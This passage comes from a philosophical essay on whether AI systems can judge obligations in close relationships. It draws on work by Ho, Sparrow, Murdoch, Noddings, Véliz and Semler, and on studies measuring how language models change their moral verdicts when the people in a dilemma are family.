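The extra thought is also much less of a fault in an adviser. Suppose that a month later the husband asks a friend whether he wronged the stranger who drowned. The friend could reasonably tell him that people are permitted to save their wives, and so could a chatbot. If he had stopped at the water's edge to ask the chatbot, his wife could have complained that he asked at all, whatever it replied.

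### Standing to interfere and to blame

In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho asks whether a robot that behaved as well as a person, but had no emotions, consciousness or sense of self, would have all the moral reasons a person has. Ho argues that it would lack "human-relative" reasons, which are agent-relative reasons that human beings have towards one another simply as human beings.

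The argument starts from P. F. Strawson's observation that people expect goodwill from one another by default, and respond to good or ill will with attitudes such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. Ho thinks that taking part in these relations gives even a stranger some reason to show concern for someone in trouble. Suppose Tom is seriously ill and has decided to end his life, and either a passer-by named Rachel or a robot stops him. Ho supposes that both are justified but finds the robot's interference worse. Tom can resent Rachel for overriding his decision, and she can explain herself and perhaps earn his forgiveness. Resenting the robot would be pointless, because it has no good or ill will.

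Ho finds the same complaint in the film *I, Robot*. After a car accident, a robot can save either a detective, Spooner, whose chance of survival is 45%, or a girl, Sarah, whose chance is 11%. Spooner tells it to save Sarah, but it saves him, and he never trusts robots again. Part of his complaint is about how the robot weighed the two lives, which a designer could change. If it had counted Sarah's survival as more than about 4.1 times as important as Spooner's, it would have saved her. But on Ho's reading, Spooner is also frustrated that he can't meaningfully resent the robot that overruled him, and changing the weights wouldn't help with that, though Ho points out that he can resent the people who deployed it.

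Human-relative reasons can be outweighed, so Ho would still send the robot if it were much better at the rescue. The argument also assumes that robots have no emotions, and Ho's conclusion would not follow if they had them. Finally, the argument is about who should interfere in someone's life, not who can judge what that person owes.

Ho makes a similar argument about blame. According to T. M. Scanlon, to blame someone is to see what they did as damaging your relationship with them, and to adjust your view of the relationship accordingly. Suppose Kate overhears Will arguing with his wife, Lizzy, about whether to buy something expensive, and tells him that he should listen to Lizzy. Will can reply that it is none of Kate's business. But if he and Lizzy are shouting in public, Kate can reasonably blame them for the noise, because they are being inconsiderate to her. Ho concludes that a robot's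 blame is always meddling, because the robot has no relationship with Will that he could damage.

In the first case, Kate lacks standing, a position from which she can properly make moral demands of another person. Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) makes such demands central to moral obligation. If you are standing on my foot, I could point out that I am in pain, which gives anyone who can help a reason to move you. Or I could demand that you get off. My demand gives you a reason only if I have the authority to make it, and in making it I assume that you can recognise that authority and answer for what you do. Darwall calls this second kind of reason second-personal.

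If AI systems cannot take part in these exchanges, that is a serious objection to Parentbot. A daughter can demand that her father keep a promise to her, and he can ask her to forgive him if he breaks it. Parentbot could produce the right words, but on Ho's view she would have nobody to forgive.

This objection is weaker against advisers, because advice isn't a demand. Darwall himself distinguishes the authority to make demands from the authority of someone who knows more. If Will asks a chatbot about the argument and it reminds him that he promised to discuss large purchases with Lizzy, the promise is a reason for him no matter who mentions it. And because he asked, he can't reasonably object that the matter is none of the chatbot's business.

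### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's objection to handing judges' and doctors' decisions to AI relies on Darwall's earlier notion of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. She argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, respect requires the judge to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. The judge has to endorse the sentence for this particular person, aware of what it will do to that person's life. A judge who merely reads out an AI system's recommendation has not done this.

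One of Susienka's reasons is that an AI system judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, whereas a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case. But this reasoning would also count against Zack's doctors, who estimate his chances from what happened to similar patients and would be negligent if they didn't. Her more convincing reason is that a person whose life is about to change deserves to have someone take that seriously and take responsibility for the decision.

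One compromise is to have the system recommend a decision and a person approve it, but Susienka doubts that the person would often overrule the system. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame when something goes wrong. Susienka allows exceptions. For instance, defendants from groups that courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop them from having one.

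Her account explains well what is wrong with Adam's behaviour. Zack can't speak for himself, and his son is the person who should take his life seriously. If Adam does whatever the app suggests without further thought, he lets his father down, even if the app is right. But Zack would have the same grievance if Adam had tossed a coin or followed a professor's instructions.

### The case that Sparrow leaves out

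In Sparrow's three cases, Adam takes moral advice from a machine, Brian takes mathematical advice from a machine, and Charles takes mechanical advice from a human being. None of the cases involves someone who takes moral advice from a human being without thinking about it, so we can add Dan, who is in exactly Adam's position. Dan phones a distinguished professor of ethics, does what she says and sleeps well that night.

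Dan seems just as shallow as Adam. If so, both went wrong by deferring on a moral question instead of thinking about it themselves. Sparrow would probably agree about Dan, because he holds that no one's advice relieves a person of responsibility and that there is no such thing as ethical expertise. But then Adam's shallowness isn't evidence that the app judges badly, because following a perfect app in the same way would also have been shallow.

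Adam could instead have asked the app which considerations he was neglecting, argued with its answers and then made up his own mind. Sparrow accepts that asking for advice can be a way of taking a decision seriously, and it is hard to see why that would change when the adviser is a machine.

Sparrow's case that machines are worse advisers than people depends on his claim about moral authority. Suppose Dan also has a neighbour who once had to make the same decision about her own father. Sparrow thinks she is the most valuable kind of adviser. She might tell Dan, "I asked them to stop, and I have never regretted it." Her statement is valuable only because she lived through the decision. It would be false if a chatbot produced it. A chatbot can at most report what other people have said about such decisions, as a book can.

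But the neighbour might also say, "You keep asking what your father's theory implies, but he never lived by it. What would he have wanted for himself?" Dan can check her remark against what he knows of his father, so its value doesn't depend on her past. The same goes for any argument whose premises he can examine. Sparrow concedes that what he calls theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, is equally useful whoever gives it. He adds that such advice often fails to move people. The neighbour's question isn't theoretical, though, and it might well move Dan.

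People also get good moral advice from novels, whose characters never lived, and from strangers whose lives they don't know. Sparrow could reply that a person with a life wrote the novel. That is true, but readers often know nothing about the author and judge the book by what it helps them to see. If a woman read an anonymous letter about caring for a dying parent and later learned that the writer had made it all up, she would rightly stop trusting the writer's testimony, but she wouldn't have to forget what she had noticed about her own mother while reading it.

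Sparrow also argues that nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one. We recognise wisdom in people partly from their lives, faces and tone of voice, which machines lack. If we can't draw the distinction, he says, then machines are neither wise nor foolish. But Adam could test the app by changing the story and seeing whether the advice changed in a sensible way. He could say that Zack had lived by his utilitarian theory, for example, or that Adam himself stood to inherit a fortune. Sparrow would say that this measures reliability, which he thinks is the wrong way to assess moral advice. Still, Adam has good reason to care whether his adviser tends to overlook things that matter, even if passing such tests falls short of moral understanding.

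### Limits on delegating and limits on judging

A human adviser could not take over Adam's decision or Marta's commitment, however much the adviser knew. The argument does count against products that people use to avoid making such decisions, but developers could change those products without changing how well the AI system judges. For example, an app could ask Adam what he thinks before giving its answer.

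An app's lack of moral authority is harder to remedy. More information won't give it a past like the neighbour's. A different design might give it part of what she has, such as a long history with one family and a memory of how its earlier advice turned out. But Sparrow thinks a machine would also have to be capable of remorse, and have a face and body expressive enough to let us tell real remorse from pretence. He struggles to imagine such a machine, and suspects it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. If he is right, this is an ontological limitation that would prevent an app from bearing the weight of a decision about Zack, or from advising Adam as someone who had been through the same thing. But it wouldn't give Adam a reason to ignore a good question about his father just because it came from his phone.

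## Moral understanding and the experience of relationships

Dan's neighbour once had to decide about her own father's treatment. The most useful thing she said to Dan was to ask what his father would have wanted. Anyone could have asked that, but perhaps only someone with her past would have thought to. People who have loved someone and had someone depend on them seem to know things that a person who had only read about it, however widely, would not. If text can't teach those things, a machine that learns from text may judge personal obligations badly, however well it argues.

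Suppose Nadia has looked after her mother, who has dementia, for six years. Oliver has never looked after anyone, but he has read everything that doctors, philosophers and novelists have written about it. Their friend Peter asks them whether it would be wrong to move his father into a care home so that Peter can spend more time with his children. Nadia may have three advantages over Oliver. She knows what it feels like when someone needs her, including the resentment it can bring. She knows her mother well enough to tell that "don't trouble yourself" means "please come". And she may notice that Peter has described the home, the fees and his children's exams without saying what his father wants.

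A person can have one of these advantages without the others. Nadia learns nothing about Peter's father from knowing her own mother. A devoted parent may feel everything that parents feel and still not notice that one of his children is miserable. A good hospital social worker can see what matters in a family she met that morning.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes understanding why something is wrong from merely knowing that it is. If Peter believes he shouldn't move his father without asking him, but only because Nadia said so, he may know it without understanding it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, sets out six abilities that Hills thinks moral understanding involves. Applied to Peter, they are the abilities to:

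- follow someone else's explanation of why moving his father without asking would be wrong;
- give that explanation in his own words;
- conclude that the move would be wrong from the fact that his father can still say where he wants to live;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the facts are a little different;
- give the right reason when told only that the move would be wrong;
- do the same for a similar case.

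People exercise all six abilities in words, so a system trained on text could in principle show all of them. The first two are weak evidence of understanding, because a system that has processed thousands of explanations may only be rephrasing one. New cases provide better evidence. Suppose Peter's father can no longer follow a conversation. Asking him is now pointless, but what he used to say about care homes matters a great deal. A system that had learned only "ask the father first" would miss this. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models can handle such changes.

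Some philosophers think moral understanding requires more than these abilities. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor say that moral agents must grasp moral life in a "richly embodied" way. Semler replies that most people probably don't. Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to put it into words. Peter's aunt might see at once that his plan is wrong but be unable to say why. Sliwa's objection should also worry anyone who tests chatbots with Hills's list, because a system that is very good at producing explanations will score well on it even if its verdicts are unreliable.

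### The mother-in-law who looked again

Nadia noticed what Peter had left out, and that ability is not among the six. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought this kind of noticing was central to morality. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but common, noisy and childish. M is a very correct person and never lets this show. Murdoch adds that D may by now have emigrated or died, so nothing M does could reveal a change of mind. In time M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and that she should look again. She comes to see D as spontaneous and youthful.

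Murdoch argued against philosophers who thought morality consisted of choices and visible actions. M has made no choice about D and treats her no differently, yet she has done something morally important. Murdoch called this "attention," a word she took from Simone Weil and used to mean a patient, just and loving look at a particular person.

If Murdoch is right, a judge can go wrong before weighing anything, by accepting a bad description. Suppose M had typed her complaints into a chatbot and asked how much she owed D. The chatbot would have had to rely on M's words. It could have asked what D had done that was so childish, as a good friend might, but it could not have looked at D again, and neither could a friend who had never met her.

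Murdoch's example is weaker evidence than it seems that loving people makes someone a better judge. M was jealous because she loved her son, so her closeness to the case distorted her view of D. A chatbot has no son to be jealous over, though its training may have given it other prejudices. M's new opinion of D is kinder, but that doesn't make it true, and Murdoch allows that a woman like M might be deceiving herself.

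### Practical judgement and the transformer

Engineers also use the word "attention" for a mechanism inside language models. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, the philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu (2025) argues that this mechanism can do some of what moral perception does. She wants AI systems to follow Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that one could will to become a universal law.

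Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy object that this test is no use until the maxim includes the right facts. For example, causing pain is wrong, but not if it is a lawful punishment, unless the court convicted an innocent man. Sanwoolu answers that human beings have practical judgement, which lets them see what rule a case falls under and revise the rule to fit. Suppose someone has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. She starts from the maxim that she should keep her promises, notices the duress, changes the maxim to allow for it, and asks whether she could will everyone to act on the new version.

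Sanwoolu argues that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, gives AI something that does the same job as practical judgement, though she doesn't think AI is the kind of thing that can have practical judgement itself. In a transformer, each token draws information from other tokens, and the model weights how much it draws from each. For example, "speak" helps to settle what "lies" means in "Speak no lies", as "down" does in "He lies down". (Most chatbots can settle the second case only when they reach "down", because their tokens draw only on earlier ones.) Sanwoolu compares this use of context with the way a person brings a particular case under a general rule.

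The comparison shows that transformers are sensitive to context, which nobody disputes. But working out what "lies" means is very different from recognizing that duress matters to a promise, and a high attention weight on the word "duress" would not show that the model had given duress its proper moral importance. A transformer's attention weights may also help produce the kind of prejudice that attention in Murdoch's sense can correct.

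Sanwoolu also told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked it to judge him as a Kantian would. Gemini responded that he had acted unethically, because resources would run out if everyone used inefficient appliances. When she asked for other possible maxims, it suggested that Harry might not be able to afford a better oven. Sanwoolu takes the second answer as a simulation of sensitivity to morally relevant facts. It is, but Nadia would have considered Harry's income before condemning him. Sanwoolu also notes that Gemini's reasoning was mostly about consequences, which is not how Kant's test works. One exchange from 2024 doesn't show much about newer models.

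The test is attractive for judging partiality because it doesn't require assigning weights, an advantage Sanwoolu doesn't discuss. A mother can will that every parent should take lunch to their own child. If every parent bribed admissions officials, though, bribes would stop giving anyone's child much of an advantage, so a maxim of bribery defeats itself. But the same is true of hiring a tutor before the entrance exam, which few people think is as bad as bribery. To get the right verdict, whoever applies the test must already see that a tutor helps a child learn, while a bribe corrupts the person who chooses. The verdict therefore depends mostly on practical judgement, or something that serves the same purpose.

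Sanwoolu's paper may not be consistent with the one she wrote with Symons. In both, she denies that AI is a moral agent. The University of Kansas, in *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, quotes her as saying that acting like a moral agent doesn't necessarily make a system one. But Symons and Sanwoolu also conclude that AI cannot properly judge the obligations of close relationships, because it must put every value on one scale. In her own paper, Sanwoolu proposes training AI by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from someone's behaviour the reward that person seems to be pursuing. That reward is normally a single number. If using a single number prevents a system from judging well what a mother owes her daughter, it would seem to prevent the system from judging well what someone owes Toby too.

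The papers are consistent if Sanwoolu means only that AI can reach the verdicts a good judge would reach, without being a judge. This position is reasonable and leaves AI a role as an adviser. But to hold it, she would have to give up the claim that having one scale stops AI from getting those verdicts right.

### Caring and the memory of being cared for

Nel Noddings gave the experience of love a larger role than Murdoch did. Her book *Caring* (1984) is one of the founding works of care ethics, which starts from relationships of dependence, such as a mother's with her baby, rather than from general principles. On Noddings's account, when Nadia cares for her mother, she is absorbed in what her mother is going through and puts her mother's needs before her own plans. The caring is complete only when her mother responds to it, even just by relaxing when Nadia comes in.

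Much of the time, caring comes naturally. When it doesn't, Noddings thinks Nadia can draw on her best memories of caring for people and being cared for, and on her wish to remain someone who cares. Noddings calls this ethical caring. Someone without such memories would have nothing to draw on, and a language model has only other people's descriptions of their memories.

However, the memories mainly supply a motive. They get Nadia out of bed at three in the morning, but they don't tell her whether her mother needs company or a doctor. Parentbot would respond at that hour without them, because it never gets tired. Noddings could say that its response would not be caring, since it would have no plans of its own to put aside and no wish to be there. But an adviser doesn't need the motive, because someone else provides the care.

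Experience of caring also covers only one side of what someone judging partiality has to weigh. Noddings wrote in 1984 that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete that caring without abandoning people she was already bound to. Critics such as Claudia Card objected that this left strangers with too little protection, and Noddings gave concern for distant people a larger place in her later work. Six years with her mother will have taught Nadia a good deal about what daughters owe, but not what she owes everyone else, and she may have had little time to think about that.

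### Moral zombies

Some philosophers think that a being without feelings can't understand obligation. An August post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) says that beauty, value, obligation and virtue depend on human feelings and perceptions, which language models lack. It asks how such software could help a philosopher to understand things "it cannot feel, see, hear, or care about". The post assumes that understanding obligation requires feeling, and *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues for that assumption.

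In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, protect the weak, betray people and insult them without feeling pleasure, guilt or sympathy. She accepts that we can imagine such creatures but denies that they would be moral agents, beings that can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do. She thinks algorithms are like zombies in some of the tasks they perform. Both lack sentience, by which she means the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain, so she thinks neither is a moral agent.

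Suppose a robot sees Nadia struggling with her shopping and carries it for her. Véliz would say that Nadia's aching arms only trigger an instruction and don't give the robot a reason to help, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. When people think about doing something, they imagine how it would affect others, and they flinch or smile at the thought because they remember their own pain and pleasure. This moves them to act. For an AI that feels nothing, Véliz writes, values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

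In another of her cases, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie stops. Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason. But suppose the zombie would not have moved if the foot had belonged to a shop dummy. Then its behavior depends on the fact that makes moving right, and the zombie is responding to her reason if that is all responding requires. If responding also requires caring about her pain, the zombie isn't doing it, but an adviser may not need to respond to reasons in that sense. Oliver could correctly tell Peter what he owes his father without caring much about either of them.

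Véliz considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. She replies that programmers can give a machine only stand-ins for moral reasons. If they tell it not to make people cry, it won't vaccinate children, and if they add an exception for vaccines, it will go wrong somewhere else. Chatbots have weakened this reply since 2021, because developers don't need to write a separate rule about vaccines for them. But a version of the reply still applies, because training often rewards answers that people approve of, and approval is only a stand-in for being right.

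She also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies that make them will escape blame for the harm they cause. That is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it doesn't show what they can understand.

Véliz claims that sentience is necessary for moral agency, but not that it is sufficient. She thinks psychopaths, who are sentient, are not full moral agents, because they feel no remorse or sympathy. She does not rule out future sentient machines, though she suspects they would need bodies like ours.

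### Whether understanding needs feeling

Semler takes the opposite side. She imagines engineers trying to build a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness. This is a broader notion than Véliz's sentience because it includes experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as seeing a square. Semler considers four things a moral agent needs: the capacity to act intentionally, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that humans usually acquire each of these through experience, but that experience isn't the only possible way. A being could have the concept of a promise without ever having felt committed to one. It could also work out that Peter's father is frightened (what psychologists call cognitive empathy) without feeling any fear itself (affective empathy).

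Several of Semler's examples concern people in a position like Oliver's. Cillian understands disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but he already understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal. People understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Having a similar experience can also mislead people. Mel has often been sad, but a person with depression could reasonably object if Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis.

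Véliz could accept nearly all of this. She says that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, provided she knows what pain is like. They disagree about whether a judge needs at least some feelings to start from, and everyone in Semler's examples has some. Semler admits this, and also that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such understanding is possible is partly speculative.

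Semler concludes that a robot with all four capacities would be a moral agent even if it were not conscious. Her weaker claim is that she has shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary must now explain why. She doesn't claim that existing AI systems are moral agents. Her conclusion is also consistent with her view, in the paper on moral agents unlike us, that we have grounds for reserving some decisions about relationships for human beings, since a machine might fully understand such a decision and still be the wrong one to make it.

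An explanation of the kind Semler asks for might be that feelings teach people how much things matter. Anyone can learn from a book that toothache is bad, but someone who has had it knows why a person would pay a week's wages to make it stop. Still, a reader could also learn that people would pay that much, and language models have processed a vast amount of writing by people who felt pain, grief and love. If models can learn enough from that writing, perhaps they don't need feelings of their own to understand how much things matter.

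Learning morality from other people raises a different problem, which Zacharus Gudmunsen discusses in *The moral decision machine* (2024). He describes a machine that responds to moral reasons as competently as people do, but only by deferring to others. He thinks this example answers the objection that machines can't respond to moral reasons, but he doubts that the machine could be a responsible moral agent, because it relies on other people's moral views. That doubt would remain even if the machine were conscious. Like the complaint against Adam and his app, it matters less if Peter examines the reasons for himself.

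### Judging without the experience

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested whether such people can judge pain in others in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The participants estimated pain from people's faces about as well as anyone else. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victims' reactions, they tended to rate the pain as less severe than other people did. Those with more empathy were less prone to this.

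Lacking the experience of pain seems to have made these people's judgements less accurate, mainly when they had nobody's reaction to go by. This gives Véliz some support, but it also suggests that other information can largely make up for the missing experience. A chatbot might be in a similar position when a user writes only "I told my sister I wasn't coming to the funeral" and doesn't mention how the sister took it. The comparison is limited because people who can't feel physical pain still feel fear, grief and affection, so the study can't show how a being with no feelings at all would judge.

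People also give good advice about relationships they have never had. In 1814 Jane Austen's niece Fanny Knight asked her whether to marry a man she was no longer sure she loved. Austen, who never married, described the man's good qualities at length, then warned Fanny that almost anything was better than marrying without affection. When Fanny seemed ready to let her aunt decide, Austen told her that only her own feelings should settle it. A married aunt would probably not have given better advice, and might have been too keen to justify her own choice. Celibate priests have also long counselled couples, and the quality of their advice has varied, as it does among married people.

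Parenthood may be a harder case. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, partly because the experience may change what they care about. But Paul is discussing how someone could rationally decide whether to have a child without knowing this, which is a different question from what she would owe the child. Someone who has never felt a parent's love can still know that a father must not leave a toddler alone by a river. She may find it harder to judge how much a mother can reasonably give up for an adult son who keeps asking for money, because she may underestimate how hard it is to refuse him.

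All of these people had more experience of relationships than a machine has. Austen had parents, suitors, and a sister she was devoted to. Even Oliver was once a child who depended on somebody. Their examples show that someone can judge a relationship well without having had one of that kind, but not that someone could judge well without ever having had a relationship. No human being could show that, because babies don't survive unless someone looks after them.

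### Which kind of limit each would be

Knowing a particular person is the most clearly epistemic of Nadia's three advantages. Oliver could gain this knowledge by spending time with Peter's father, and a chatbot could gain some of it if Peter described his father well. Learning how to interpret what someone says takes longer. Symons and Sanwoolu point out that parents interpret a child's demands with the adult the child may become in mind, so they sometimes have to refuse what the child wants now. To do this for a particular child, a parent needs to know what the child was like last year and what the child tends to regret. An AI system could keep such a record, but it might still miss what people reveal only to those they trust, though some people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from their families.

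Seeing what matters in a situation also looks epistemic. Oliver might get better at it with practice, and a different kind of training might improve a chatbot that doesn't ask about Peter's father. Nothing in Hills's list or Murdoch's example shows that a machine couldn't learn it. Véliz would disagree, because she thinks only a being with feelings can perceive something as mattering. But if a system reliably picked out the same facts as Nadia, including in unfamiliar cases, Peter would have little reason to care whether it perceived them the way she does.

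Knowing what a relationship feels like might depend on what kind of thing the knower is. If language models feel nothing, as Véliz and Semler both assume of current AI, then no amount of reading will give them this knowledge. Whether some other kind of machine could have it depends on what consciousness requires, which is unsettled. Lacking this knowledge may sometimes make an AI adviser's judgement less accurate, but it matters more when the AI is a party to the relationship. A daughter who wakes Parentbot because she has a fever may get the right advice, but she may also want someone who is worried about her.

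## Experiments with language models on relational dilemmas

A good adviser would notice that Peter had said nothing about his father's wishes, and would change its advice if his father could no longer express any. Researchers can test for this responsiveness without knowing whether a model feels anything, by changing one fact in a dilemma and seeing whether the model's answer changes. One such test replaces the mother in the lunch case with a school cook to see whether a chatbot still favours the same girl.

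### Statements about impartiality and loyalty

Some earlier studies asked models only whether they agreed with general statements. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini et al., 2024), for example, gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. One part measures "impartial beneficence", the view that we should promote everybody's good equally, and the other measures willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Most of the models favoured impartial beneficence and rejected such harm, a combination that matched neither the standard moral theories nor the answers of ordinary people.

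Those models' high scores for impartial beneficence may show only that the models think morality demands a lot, not that they would have told the mother to share the lunch. Only one of the scale's five statements about impartial beneficence says that we shouldn't favour people close to us. The other four, all of which a devoted father could accept, concern sacrificing a leg to save a life, donating a kidney, giving away spare money, and whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm.

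Models' answers to general moral statements can also differ from their judgements about cases. Nunes and colleagues, cited in Kirgis's *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), found that models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values were often inconsistent with their ratings of particular misdeeds.

Kirgis gave 21 models 116 one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour and asked how wrong each was on a scale from 0 to 4. Other researchers had already shown the same descriptions to a representative sample of Americans. The descriptions follow the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models differed most from the Americans on loyalty, rating disloyal acts as less serious. Each company's larger and more capable models were generally further from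 the American average. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value.

However, one of the disloyal acts is an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Someone could see little wrong with that and still think a father must put his daughter first. Kirgis's results concern loyalty in general, including loyalty to firms, so they are weak evidence of how models judge what relatives and friends owe each other.

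### Strangers and family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested partiality much more directly. They started from MoralChoice, a collection of dilemmas based on ten common moral rules, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not break the law", and kept only those in which exactly one of the two actions breaks the rule. In one dilemma, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model must choose between "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader".

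They then used GPT-4o to draft up to three new versions of each dilemma. In the relational version of the hostage case, the gang has kidnapped "your family". A second version adds that killing the leader could prevent further deaths and crimes, and a third describes the hostages' terrified screams. The resulting dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base dilemmas, 178 relational versions, 269 versions with stated consequences and 138 with vivid suffering.

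The wording makes the model a party to the dilemma, but the model has no family and nobody will die whatever it answers. A model that chooses "I kill the leader" hasn't risked anything for anyone, so the experiment can't show whether a model could be bound by an obligation. The experiment can still show whether a model treats a relationship as a reason for the person who has it, which an adviser needs to be able to do.

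Sauter and Schirmer measure the effect with what they call the contextual preference shift:

shift = P(breaking the rule in the new version) − P(breaking the rule in the base version)

To estimate each probability, they asked every question ten times in each of three wordings and both orders of the two actions, which gives 60 answers. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 24 of 60 when they are family. The probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40, a shift of 10 percentage points, and the model usually refuses to kill in both cases. If the counts had been 27 and 33, the shift would also have been 10 points, but the model's usual answer would have changed from refusing to killing.

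When a model gave no valid answer to one of the wordings, Sauter and Schirmer entered a probability of 0.5 for it. This could produce a shift that wasn't in the model's answers. For example, a model that chose to kill the leader 10% of the time when asked about strangers, and refused to answer about family, would show a shift of 40 percentage points. But refusals and unusable answers made up less than 5% of the total for most models, so they can't explain the general pattern.

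Of the 22 models, 19 usually followed the rule in the base dilemmas. Nearly all became more willing to break it in the new versions, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The table gives average shifts in percentage points. The model figures cover the 108 dilemmas that have all three new versions, and the human figures come from a separate survey on 20 dilemmas.

| Who answered | Stated consequences | Vivid suffering | Close relationship |
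|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic models | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Meta models | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek models | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Alibaba models | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral models and offshoots | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| People surveyed | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

Models varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, responded most to suffering and relationships. Size also seemed to matter among the models whose size is public. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters shifted by 3.1 points on average for relationships, while the two with more than 100 billion, both from DeepSeek, shifted by 10.7. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were less sensitive to the changes than their older ones, so we can't assume that models become more partial as they improve.

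The effect of a close relationship also depended on the rule at stake. Across all models, it added 15.7 points to the probability of depriving someone of pleasure, 8.4 to that of depriving someone of freedom, 4.5 to that of breaking the law and 4.1 to that of killing. It makes sense that family should be a better excuse for depriving someone of pleasure than for killing them. Some of this difference may be arithmetical, because the same influence changes a probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. The rule against cheating had only one relational version, so the study can't show whether models would refuse to excuse parents who bribe a college.

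Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that the size of the shift doesn't depend on how strictly a model keeps rules in the base dilemmas. The line they fitted for relationships was

P(relational version) = 0.10 + 0.89 × P(base version).

On this line, a model that breaks the rule 20% of the time for strangers breaks it about 28% of the time for someone close, and a model that starts at 50% rises to about 54.5%. The stricter model shifts slightly more, but with only 22 models, the results are also consistent with equal shifts. Either way, a developer who finds that a model rarely breaks rules for strangers can't infer that it will be equally strict when a user's brother is involved.

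### Comparing the models with people

For the survey, Sauter and Schirmer showed 132 people one version of each of the 20 dilemmas, so nobody saw the same dilemma with both a stranger and a relative. On average, 57% chose to break the rule in the base version and 69% in the relational version. Relationships changed people's choices the most (a shift of 0.122, against 0.083 for consequences), but on average they changed the models' choices the least.

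This contrast is less certain than the averages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for people's relational shift is 0.05 to 0.19, and the one for consequences is 0.04 to 0.13. The intervals overlap so much that another 20 dilemmas might have put the two in the opposite order. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer think may have favoured relationships over calculation. 86% of the participants had a European background and 71% were under 35, so they don't represent people in general.

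Sauter and Schirmer also looked at whether the models that agree with people about the base dilemmas shift on the same dilemmas as people do. GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority view, or with the lack of one, on 13 of the 20 base dilemmas, more than any other model. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 7. They then calculated a rank correlation for each model, which is 1 if the dilemmas fall in the same order by how much they moved people and how much they moved the model, and around 0 if there is no connection. Although OpenHermes agreed with people less often, its shifts matched theirs more closely than GPT-4o mini's did, with correlations of 0.52 versus 0.40 for consequences and 0.61 versus 0.50 for suffering.

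The correlations for relationships were mostly low. GPT-5.1 scored 0.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.09. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only one of the 22 models, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, reached that for relationships, which is about what chance alone would produce. But 18 of the 22 correlations were positive, so the models' answers may weakly track people's sense of when family matters.

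Some individual cases are more revealing than the correlations. People's judgments changed a lot when the relationship made an onlooker responsible for someone's care, for instance when the person who needed a law broken was a parent rather than a stranger. Many models' judgments changed less in such cases, though some changed clearly when a sibling needed help with rehabilitation. When a dilemma included a direct order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, changing the relationship affected people's judgments but hardly affected the models'. In other cases, people ignored a family tie because it didn't override a professional duty, while models often responded to it anyway. This mistake would matter in the case of the mother who serves the school's meals, since she isn't permitted to give her daughter extra food from the canteen.

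These findings do not establish how partial a model ought to be. William Godwin would have wanted no relational shift, and many partialists would want a large shift in some dilemmas and none in others. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating people's answers as the ideal, because people favour their own group in ways that can be unjust. A model that reproduced the survey's 12 points exactly would match the 132 people surveyed, but those people could themselves be too partial or not partial enough.

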